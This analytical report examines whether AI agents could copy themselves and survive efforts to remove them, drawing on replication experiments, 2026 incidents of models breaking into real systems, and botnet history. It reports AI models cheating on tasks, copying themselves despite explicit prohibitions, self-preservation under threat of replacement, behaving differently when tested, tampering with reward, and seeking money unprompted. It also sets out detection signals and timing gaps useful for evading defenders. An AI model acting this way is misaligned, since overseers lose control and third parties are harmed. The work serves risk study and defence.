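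Moving the weights is another obstacle. At 20 megabits a second, a common upload speed for home connections, sending 26 gigabytes takes about three hours and sending 3 terabytes takes two weeks. An agent could instead download public weights from the internet, as Zhou and Freeman point out, and home downloads are usually faster than uploads. The agent would still need somewhere to run them.

A model can also be small enough to fit on one cheap device. Saxton ran a 1-billion-parameter model from Google, compressed to 768 megabytes, at home on a small computer with 4 gigabytes of memory. Saxton gave the model three rules and a list of three devices it could control. It followed the rules, but then tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. One evening's experiment with an older model is weak evidence, but it suggests that this model was far from able to manage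 an installation on unfamiliar hardware.

Gaming computers are a more worrying middle case. At half a byte per parameter, a 30-billion-parameter model takes up about 15 gigabytes, so it fits on a gaming GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory and runs far faster there than on a TV box. The models that copied themselves in Palisade's tests were about this size. The hardware limit therefore rules out the largest models almost everywhere outside data centres and makes small models very slow on household gadgets, but it does little to stop small models from running on good personal computers.

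### What copies learned from one another

Results in Anthropic's installation task rose from 45 percent to as much as 84 percent when small models left notes for later copies. This is the clearest measurement in either study of copies improving without a better model.

A gain of this size would matter a great deal in a chain of copies. If five installations had to succeed in a row with one try at each, copies would complete the chain about 2 percent of the time at a 45 percent success rate (0.45⁵) and 42 percent of the time at an 84 percent rate (0.84⁵). However, 84 percent was the best result, not the average. Even perfect notes could only raise the success rate at this step from 45 to 100 percent, or by a factor of 2.2. After that, copies would have to get better at something else, such as finding machines or breaking into them, and notes about one device may not help much with another.

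The copies of the Toronto worm shared information more directly. A new copy learned from its parent which machines were left to attack, and a copy could use a password that another copy had found to get into a different machine. This information helps only within one network, since the passwords and the list of machines are useless in the next.

The worm also rewrote its own code several times after failed attempts, although Guan and colleagues had not told it to improve itself. The experiment gives no sign that these changes made later copies better at spreading. Spread slowed over the week, mainly because the worm was running out of easy targets, so any improvement between generations would have been hard to see.

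Both studies therefore give much stronger evidence that agents can adapt to particular machines than that a population of agents keeps improving. Adapting to particular machines may be enough for agents to keep spreading during a halt. An agent that can adapt to each machine it finds doesn't need to improve over time, as long as it keeps finding machines with flaws it can exploit.

People could also improve the agents during a halt by building better harnesses. Small models failed Anthropic's eight-device test because they couldn't combine the steps. In the Toronto worm, the harness did much of that work for a small model by ordering the stages and automating most of the copying. A similar harness might let a small model that anyone can already download pass Anthropic's test without further training.

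## Whether agents copy themselves without being told to

In the replication tests described so far, people told the agents to copy themselves or gave them tasks that were parts of self-replication. An agent might also start copying itself without being told to. How much this matters depends on who else could start the same agent replicating.

### When the answer matters

Anyone can tell an agent built on an open-weight model to copy itself, so whether it would do so unprompted makes little difference to whether a population of replicators gets started.

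Whether a model copies itself without being told to matters much more for a leading closed model than for an open-weight one. Outsiders can't launch copies of a closed model without stealing its weights, so the model's own behaviour is one of the few ways it could escape its developer's control.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that any model has a 10 percent chance of starting to replicate by itself within a year. If there is also an 80 percent chance that someone launches an open model as a replicator, the total chance of replication is 1 − 0.2 × 0.9, or 82 percent. Making the model perfectly obedient would lower that by only two points. If the chance that someone steals and launches a closed model is 5 percent, the total is 14.5 percent, and perfect obedience would cut it by about two thirds.

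Even a very rare tendency for agents to copy themselves could matter, because companies run so many agents. If agents tried it in one task out of a million, a company whose agents did ten million tasks a day would have ten attempts every day.

### Why copying could help with a task

An agent can have a reason to copy itself even without a survival instinct. Agents with very different goals can benefit from the same intermediate steps, such as staying switched on and getting more resources. This idea is called instrumental convergence.

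Suppose a task takes *T* hours and there is a chance *h* each hour that somebody shuts down the agent's machine. The agent finishes with probability

s = (1 − h)^T

If a second copy works independently on another machine, the chance that at least one copy finishes is 1 − (1 − s)². If *h* is 1 percent and the task takes 100 hours, the second copy raises the chance of success from 37 to 60 percent. For a one-hour task, the chance rises only from 99 to 99.99 percent, which hardly justifies the effort. The incentive to make a copy therefore grows as agents take on longer tasks.

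Oversight weakens an agent's reason to copy itself. If people who discovered the backup would stop both it and the original agent, the backup in the 100-hour example would help only if the chance of discovery were below about 39 percent.

This shows that copying can be useful, but not that a model will do it. What a model does depends largely on what its training rewarded, and the evidence about those rewards is less reassuring. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) explains that companies reward models for solving hard problems, or for appearing to, and usually give them limited computing power. On one programming task that METR had made very hard, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of attempts. In another case, the same model had instructions to use OpenAI's GPT-3.5, but the account had no credit left. After noting that the scorer checked only the output, it found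 a free model online and used that instead.

An agent that behaves like this might well start another instance of itself to finish a job. It has much less reason to copy its weights outside the company, because the company already has the computers it needs.

### Twenty-one agents with a service to run

The main experiments on unprompted copying come from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested 21 agents built on 18 models, with three of the models run both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Each agent ran as an online service on a cluster of machines and had permission to start more services there. The instructions didn't mention copying. Each agent took two tests, with ten trials per test.

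In the load test, requests piled up and the agent had to restore its service to a healthy state. Three copies, including the original, were enough. In the termination test, the agent had to keep its service available while an automated process kept shutting copies down. The agent succeeded if it set up a separate service, beyond the reach of that process, with at least three copies. The researchers also recorded how often each agent made more copies than the task required. The table gives results for eight of the agents.

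| Agent | Load test: too many copies | Termination test: too many copies | Termination test: success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| QwQ-32B | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (no extended reasoning) | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
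| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that over half of the 21 agents showed "a pronounced tendency toward uncontrolled self-replication". Fourteen agents made too many copies at least once in the load test, and 11 did in the termination test. Twelve did so in more than half their trials in at least one test, which supports the conclusion. But the tendency depended heavily on the situation. Six agents made too many copies in most of their load test trials and seven in most of their termination test trials, and only one did so in both.

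A few months earlier, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) had drawn a milder conclusion from the load test, rating most models as a manageable risk for self-replication and placing only some reasoning models in the next zone up. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) then republished the termination results in an update of that report. The three publications share authors and data, so they amount to one study. The newest models it tested date from the first half of 2025.

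The researchers also gave four agents a version of the load test that forbade them to consume or interfere with the cluster's resources. Qwen3-32B, running without reasoning, still copied itself in nine of ten trials, and o4-mini did so in two, down from nine without the prohibition. The paper's text says the Claude models complied perfectly, but according to its results table, only Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped, while Claude Sonnet 4 kept copying itself in all ten trials.

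These violations are more worrying than the main results because the agents broke an explicit limit. But the limit more or less contradicted the task, since adding copies was the obvious way to reduce the load.

A final version kept the rule and added that an agent that failed would be shut down and replaced. o4-mini then copied itself in three trials, up from two, and made too many copies in two, up from none. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to disregard limits when self-preservation is at stake, but with ten trials, such small differences could easily be due to chance.

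### Keeping a service running or trying to spread

Shanghai AI Lab says that an agent has replication intent when it makes an "internal decision" to copy itself in response to the state of the system rather than a command. By that standard, ordinary cloud software that adds copies of a website when traffic rises comes close to having intent too. The agents had been told to keep a service running, and adding copies is the normal way to do that when a service is busy. In the termination test, the researchers defined success as the same separate service that they called an escape.

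Many of the extra copies look like mistakes. Liu and colleagues describe a trial in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet set up a working replacement service, checked the old one, saw that it was still shrinking and set up a second replacement. Qwen3-8B once added copies of a service that wasn't its own. In another trial, the same model wrote in its reasoning that its new copies might not have started working yet, so it waited before adding more.

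Across all 21 agents, the rate of making too many copies in one test was almost unrelated to the rate in the other (correlation −0.14). If the agents had a steady drive to multiply, those that made too many copies in one test should have tended to do so in both. The scoring may explain part of this. In a published record, Qwen2.5-72B repeatedly requests nine copies within the shrinking service, yet its score for excess copies in the termination test is zero.

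Only the open-weight agents copied their weights, so the agents built on Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's models did not replicate in the full sense.

Zhang and colleagues compare their tests to car crash tests, which are also simplified but still useful. They point out that many individual developers give agents direct control of a cluster without the access limits a large company would have, and they cite a real case in which a misconfigured agent kept adding copies on a user's cluster indefinitely. These points justify the study well as a test of careless resource use, and careless copying could be expensive, but the study is much weaker evidence that agents copy themselves in order to persist.

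As a control, researchers could give the same agents the same job for somebody else's service. If an agent made just as many unnecessary copies of that unrelated program, the cause would be poor judgement about capacity. If it made more unnecessary copies of itself than of the other program, self-preservation would be a more plausible explanation.

### Staged escapes and the absence of spontaneous ones

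Earlier experiments looked for self-preservation more directly. In a set from December 2024, Apollo Research gave models a goal and let them discover that they were going to be replaced. Some copied what appeared to be their own weights to another machine. The situation was artificial, and the models are now several generations old. The UK AI Security Institute cited growing evidence, when it introduced its RepliBench tests, that leading models may try to evade human control "under the right conditions".

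As of December 2025, AISI had tested more than 30 leading systems over two years and reported no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. How reassuring this is depends on how hard anyone looked. AISI's replication tests measured whether models could complete assigned tasks. It also searched over 2,700 records of past tests for spontaneous behaviour, but it was looking for deliberate underperformance. In a few of those records, models noticed they were being tested and acted differently, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to ordinary use.

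AISI and the Shanghai researchers may also disagree more about what "self-replication" means than about the facts. AISI's report describes it as models making new copies of themselves "without being explicitly prompted to do so". On a literal reading, the agents in Shanghai had already done that by the summer of 2025, but AISI presumably meant something more like an escape.

In its 2026 study of AI companies, METR relied mainly on what agents had done during real work and difficult tasks, and gave little weight to propensity benchmarks and staged demonstrations.

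### The break-ins of 2026

The UK government said that no model tested for AISI's 2025 report had shown "harmful or spontaneous behaviour". But in July 2026, two companies disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests, in some cases as early as April. In August, AISI reported that one of those models had also misbehaved in one of AISI's own tests.

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had got out of a sealed test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations in six of those runs. The exercises required the models to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. The models were told they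 had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the connection open.

Three different models were involved, and they reacted differently to signs that the targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it was attacking a real system, and carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 reasoned early on that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation.
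- An unreleased research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

Anthropic says that Claude did not copy itself out or deliberately try to escape in any of these cases. The company also says it saw no sign of a model pursuing its own goal. Mythos 5 came closest to spreading when it published ordinary malware that ran on 15 real systems before a public software registry removed it. The malware was not a copy of Claude.

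The evidence about OpenAI's agents is less direct. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* concludes that both companies' models stayed focused on their assigned tests. According to Derelict, OpenAI had started the agents itself, and they stopped when their budgets ran out. Neither account describes an agent copying itself.

Even so, the incidents support part of the theoretical argument. Mythos 5 needed a phone number for one step of its plan, so it tried several ways of getting money to pay for one, though nobody had told it to raise money. All the attempts failed, but they show an agent seeking resources because a narrow task seemed to require them. An agent might copy itself for a similar reason.

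Anthropic's review also gives a rough upper limit on how often Claude might try to copy itself out. If there were no attempts, and the review would have caught any that occurred, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 47,000 runs (3 ÷ 141,006, a standard approximation for the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval). At that rate, a million similar runs would produce about 21 attempts. The runs were security exercises without the usual safeguards, so the rate in everyday use could be quite different.

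### How training changes the tendency

Anthropic's follow-up a month later, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models. One was motivated reasoning, in that the models may have explained away signs that the internet was real. The other was a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The follow-up also mentioned the separate incident at AISI, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. That test deliberately gave the model internet access, so a false belief that it was offline can't explain what it did.

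Anthropic suspected that flawed training tasks had contributed. To test this, it trained a model on 80 real training tasks that models could pass by cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training misbehaved less, and so did several of Anthropic's public models.

The experiment didn't measure self-replication, but it suggests that a company could unintentionally make a model more likely to grab resources. The problem already arises in practice. When Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month in spring 2026, it flagged more than 10 percent of the tasks as faulty, including some that rewarded cheating.

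While training was halted, no company could accidentally produce a stronger model with a worse tendency, but companies would also be left with the tendencies of their existing models unless the halt allowed further safety training. Of the three models in Anthropic's incidents, only the newest stopped by itself. Anthropic warns against reading much into that, since the three cases were not a controlled comparison.

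### Unauthorised agents inside AI companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, concluded that agents at the four AI companies it studied plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, in which agents run inside a company without permission.

It also concluded that they could not hide a sizeable one from an active investigation, or keep it going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. 80,000 Hours explains that starting a few agents takes only enough permissions and a gap in monitoring, but staying hidden takes a long series of careful decisions, which current agents are bad at making.

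METR's finding is about what agents could plausibly do, and METR did not report that any had done it. It found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits, sometimes egregiously. But it knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

A rogue deployment with a motive like this might be fairly modest. An agent that started extra instances to finish a task might have no use for them afterwards, though they could keep running if nothing stopped them. An agent that sought lasting power would have a reason to keep them, hide them and make more. METR's evidence mostly shows the first kind of motive, but METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months as agents became more capable.

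## Whether a population of copies can be shut down

Defenders can shrink a population of agents without finding every copy at once, as long as they remove copies faster than the copies make new ones. Slowing the copying therefore helps, as does speeding up the removal. Eliminating the last copies is much harder, and defenders of ordinary networks have often failed to do it.

### What defenders can act on

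| Measure | Main effect | Does it depend on model progress? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing flaws and weak passwords | Slows copying | A lot, because stronger models find more flaws for both sides |
| Dividing networks | Slows copying | Little, because no agent can use a connection that doesn't exist |
| Watching for large transfers and unusual GPU use | Speeds up removal | Somewhat, because stronger agents may hide better |
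| Action by cloud companies and model hosts | Both | Somewhat, because stronger agents may pass more easily as real customers |
| Payment controls | Slows copying, and ends rentals that agents can't pay for | Somewhat, for the same reason |
| Seizing machines | Speeds up removal | Little, once the police know where a machine is |

Patching a single flaw won't stop a worm that works out a new attack for each machine, but it slows the worm down. However, *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the annual report of Google's security business Mandiant, estimates that attackers exploit flaws an average of seven days before a patch comes out. At that average, a company would be exposed for seven days even if it installed the patch immediately, and for 37 days if it took 30 days to install it.

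Guan and colleagues recommend dividing a network so that each machine can connect only to the machines it needs. They also recommend "zero trust", in which a machine has to prove its identity even to others in the same company. Neither measure requires knowing which flaw the worm will use next.

A replicating agent also leaves signs defenders can look for. Air and colleagues list large file transfers, unusual GPU activity, newly started inference software and network scanning. But their agents moved the weights in several ways and set up each copy differently, so there was no fixed pattern to search for. AI companies also move and start models routinely, so the signs are much more useful in a hospital or a law firm, where nobody should need to send 119 gigabytes. Such an organisation could also cap outgoing traffic. At 10 megabits a second, that transfer would take 26 hours, though the cap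 wouldn't help if the new machine downloaded public weights itself.

Cloud companies can shut down a rented machine within minutes of learning what is on it, and banks and sellers can ask customers to prove who they are. Identity checks worked well against the models that the UK AI Security Institute tested in early 2025, though those models are now old. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, concludes that export controls and similar tools can delay the spread of AI but may not contain it permanently. Sytsma thinks governments will eventually have to control the things that let models cause harm, more than the models themselves. For replicators, those would mainly be computing power, money and badly protected machines.

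No single authority controls all the open networks that a replicating population could run on. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that once such a population is loose, "no party can enforce shutdown" across them. No single party could shut down the large botnets of the past either, but companies and police suppressed several of them by working together.

### Three botnets and what was left of them

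| Botnet | Size | Response | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker (from November 2008) | 9 to 15 million computers, by early estimates | From February 2009, a group of companies blocked the web addresses it used to get instructions | Nearly a million infected computers six years later |
| Mirai (from August 2016) | About 600,000 devices at its peak | Its three creators pleaded guilty in December 2017 | Variants built from its published code |
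| Emotet (from 2014) | More than 1.6 million computers in 2020 and early 2021 | Police from eight countries took over its servers in January 2021 and removed it from infected computers that April | It returned in November 2021 |

The Conficker worm was cleaned up slowly, even though Microsoft had released a patch a month before it appeared and the attackers later abandoned it. Infections fell from 9 million machines to 1 million in six years, or only about 0.1 percent a day. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found that national centres set up to help people clean their computers had made no visible difference. If each copy of an AI agent made one new copy every ten days, defenders would have to remove 10 percent of the copies a day just to stop the population growing. The comparison is rough, because Conficker was still infecting some new machines, but it suggests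 that removing several percent a day would take far more effort than defenders put into Conficker.

Owners of infected machines might well make the effort to remove an AI agent. Conficker did little damage once companies had cut off its instructions, so most owners had no reason to notice it. But an agent that takes over a GPU worth $1.50 an hour costs the owner $36 a day in lost use.

Emotet's return shows the risk of ending a shutdown effort too early. Police seized the botnet's servers and deleted the malware from victims' machines, but criminals rebuilt it ten months later with the help of another botnet.

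### How AI replicators differ

The operators of all three botnets sent commands through servers they controlled, so defenders could disable much of a botnet by blocking or seizing a few addresses. Guan and colleagues point out that their worm has "no single point of control" because the model runs on the infected machines. Defenders would have to deal with each infected machine, or at least each one with a GPU.

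Mirai reached its peak only after someone added a new way for it to break into home routers. A capable agent might not need a person to do that.

But Mirai's program was small enough to run on a security camera. Models like those in Palisade Research's tests need a data-centre GPU, or at least a good gaming computer. Live in the Future, a technology website, notes that machines with powerful GPUs are often among the best protected. An AI population would therefore probably be much smaller than Conficker and easier to spot, but harder to stop with a patch. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI at a Swiss business school, described Palisade's agent as "more a worm with a planner attached" in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. If that is right, most of what defenders learned from botnets still applies, except seizing the command servers.

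### Copying in an hour, detection in two weeks

Air and colleagues contrast the 30 to 60 minutes their agents take to copy themselves with the median of 10 days that Mandiant's 2024 report gives for detecting an intruder. Kutscher gives a median of 14 days for 2025, up from 11 in 2024. Mandiant (2026) attributes the rise largely to intruders who hide in often unmonitored equipment at the edge of a network. The median for espionage was 122 days.

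The contrast is alarming, but the comparison is unfair because the one-hour figure leaves out the search for a suitable machine. If every copy made another each hour, one agent would have more than eight billion descendants after 33 hours. Suppose instead that finding a machine takes five days and that the agent then needs three one-hour tries. Each new copy would take 123 hours, and halving the time per try would reduce that to 121.5 hours, about 1 percent less.

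Mirai slowed down in this way. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis et al., 2017) reports that it doubled every 75 minutes at first and infected about 65,000 devices in 20 hours. At that pace it would have reached 600,000 about four hours later. Instead, it took until late November, almost four months after it appeared, because it had quickly used up the easiest targets.

The detection figure is also a poor guide to how long a copy would last. It comes from break-ins by human attackers at organisations that Mandiant investigated. A language model on a company's GPU might be noticed within hours, whereas one on a student's gaming computer might run for a year.

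The median lifespan doesn't show how long the longest-lived copies last, and those copies make most of the new ones. In this invented example, each copy makes 0.1 new copies a day and most copies last only a day or two.

| 90% of copies last | The other 10% last | Average life | New copies per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 122 days | 14 days | 1.4 |
| 1 day | 122 days | 13.1 days | 1.3 |
| 2 days | 61 days | 7.9 days | 0.8 |

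In the top row, the population grows even though the median life is only two days. Catching the short-lived copies twice as fast has little effect, but halving the survival time of the long-lived ones makes the population shrink. Defenders would therefore gain most from checking places nobody currently looks, such as old servers and home computers.

Defenders could also trace one copy to the next. A copy that received its weights directly from another machine may have left a record of that machine's address, and if every discovery led to one more, defenders would remove copies twice as fast. But these records may be deleted before anyone finds the copy. Kutscher reports that some intruders stayed hidden for nearly 400 days, while organisations commonly keep their logs for only 90.

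### AI that works for the defenders

Sourbut says that much of cyber defence consists of finding flaws at least as soon as attackers do. Leading models are now very good at this. Live in the Future reports that Mozilla's AI system found 271 flaws in the Firefox browser. Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their worm to find weaknesses in a network and patch them.

AI can also prove that certain flaws are absent. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes a project with Anthropic's partner Theorem in which Claude wrote computer-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it had found. Work like this used to take years. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

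A proof that a program is free of some flaw, such as memory errors that crash it, is valuable against replicators because it holds no matter how clever the attacker is. But each proof covers only the property someone chose to prove, sometimes only for inputs up to a certain size. Proofs also don't protect a machine whose owner kept the default password or chose the wrong settings, and Guan and colleagues' worm exploited such mistakes too.

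Whether a halt would help defenders depends mainly on how quickly they could fix flaws with and without stronger models. Suppose today's models can find 1,000 serious flaws in important software, and defenders fix 50 a month. During a halt, they would finish in 20 months. Without a halt, suppose new models expose another 75 flaws a month. The backlog would then grow by 25 a month. If the new models also let defenders fix 100 a month, clearing the backlog would take 40 months. Defenders would finish sooner without a halt only if stronger models let them fix more than 125 flaws a month, two and a half times as many as now.

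Models may soon be able to write and test most patches themselves, but somebody still has to install them. Hospitals and factories often delay installation because an update might break something. A stronger model would probably help less with installing patches than with writing and testing them.

A coordinated halt would probably help defenders, but a long halt by closed developers alone could easily hurt them. In a coordinated halt, defenders would keep the lead that closed models have over open-weight ones in cybersecurity. They could continue using the best existing models to find flaws before replicators running on weaker models could exploit them. If only the closed developers halted, defenders would lose that lead once open-weight models caught up.

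### Plans for an emergency

If ordinary security failed, governments would need a plan, and most plans so far are proposals from researchers. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides the response into containment, which stops an AI system from spreading and operating freely, and neutralisation, which removes the threat. Containment may leave the system intact for a while, and if a government lifts its emergency measures before neutralisation, the system starts spreading again from where it was.

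For an AI that deliberately resists control, Gruetzemacher proposes three levels of response:

- closer monitoring, isolating particular machines and deploying AI against the rogue system;
- shutting down parts of networks and denying the system computing power, with help from other countries;
- shutting down power and factories, and accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse.

Using the highest level against a few thousand slow copies on gaming computers would be absurd, because it could harm many more people than the agents were likely to. Gruetzemacher also wants countries to make their supplies of food, medicine and electricity sturdier beforehand. That would reduce the harm from a shutdown, so officials would be more willing to order one when they needed to.

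Even drastic measures might not work. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for RAND, an American research institute, examines three such measures: shutting down the global internet, damaging electronics with a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, and releasing specialised AI to hunt the rogue system. None seemed likely to be reliable. An internet shutdown would stop agents from copying themselves to distant machines, but a copy with its own weights could keep running and start spreading again when the internet came back.

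Governments would also have to realise what was happening. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, ran four sessions of an exercise in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack. According to RAND's full report, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible only in the second turn, about a week into the game. A population that doubled every three days would grow fivefold in that week. One that doubled every two weeks would grow by only about 40 percent, so the delay would matter much less.

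In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) propose a warning scale from 0 to 5. At level 1, the signs appear only in research or controlled tests. At level 5, control has broken down and corrections no longer work. The scale would give people a useful common way to describe warning signs, but the attack on Hugging Face is hard to place on it. It began in a controlled test, which suggests level 1, but it affected a real company, and measurable harm is one of the signs of level 4. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) argued in December that the ability to detect a loss of control still hadn't kept up with what AI can do.

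Official preparation is at an early stage. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found in 2025 that governments had no common framework for such emergencies. NIST, the US standards agency, and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation plan two pieces of guidance. One would update advice on responding to cyberattacks against AI systems. The other would cover AI misuse and malfunction, particularly where they threaten national security or public safety, and would be the better fit for a replicating agent.

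RAND also had 24 experts rate legal and policy measures against catastrophic harm from AI. In the resulting report, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) advise decision-makers to consider concentrating on the more promising measures that don't need the federal government. For the near term, they suggest programmes for disclosing problems and legal protection for researchers. These measures would help people find and report dangerous models or weak systems earlier, but they wouldn't remove a copy that was already running.

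### If some copies survive

Removing nearly all of a large population is much easier than removing all of it. To have an even chance of eliminating 10,000 copies in one sweep, defenders would need about a 99.993 percent chance of finding each copy. If they found 99.9 percent, about ten copies would be left, and with a doubling time of two weeks they would grow back to 10,000 in about 140 days. Gruetzemacher warns that a rogue system might also leave dormant copies on scattered devices. A dormant copy uses no GPU and sends no traffic, so it would lack most of the signs defenders look for.

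Yet a small population is also fragile, and defenders can often finish the job by keeping up the pressure. Suppose that *n* copies remain, and that each makes *b* new copies a day on average while defenders remove copies at the same rate. The expected size of the population stays constant, but the chance that it has died out by day *t* is

(bt / (1 + bt))ⁿ

With *b* at 0.1 a day, ten copies have about a 76 percent probability of dying out within a year by chance alone. For 100 copies, the probability is only about 7 percent. Reducing a population from 100 copies to ten is therefore well worth doing, even if nobody can find the last few. The formula leaves out dormant copies and assumes nobody launches more.

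A surviving population of ten might do very little harm. It could commit some fraud and waste some electricity, and security teams would handle it like the remains of an old botnet. The danger is that a better model becomes available and the survivors install it. If that model is public, anyone could launch new agents with it on release day, so the old population would add much to the danger only if it had kept something useful, such as money, passwords or access to well-placed machines. Survivors with those resources could use the better model before defenders had prepared for it. A halt that covered open-weight developers would delay this, and the longer it lasted, the more likely a small population would be to die out first.
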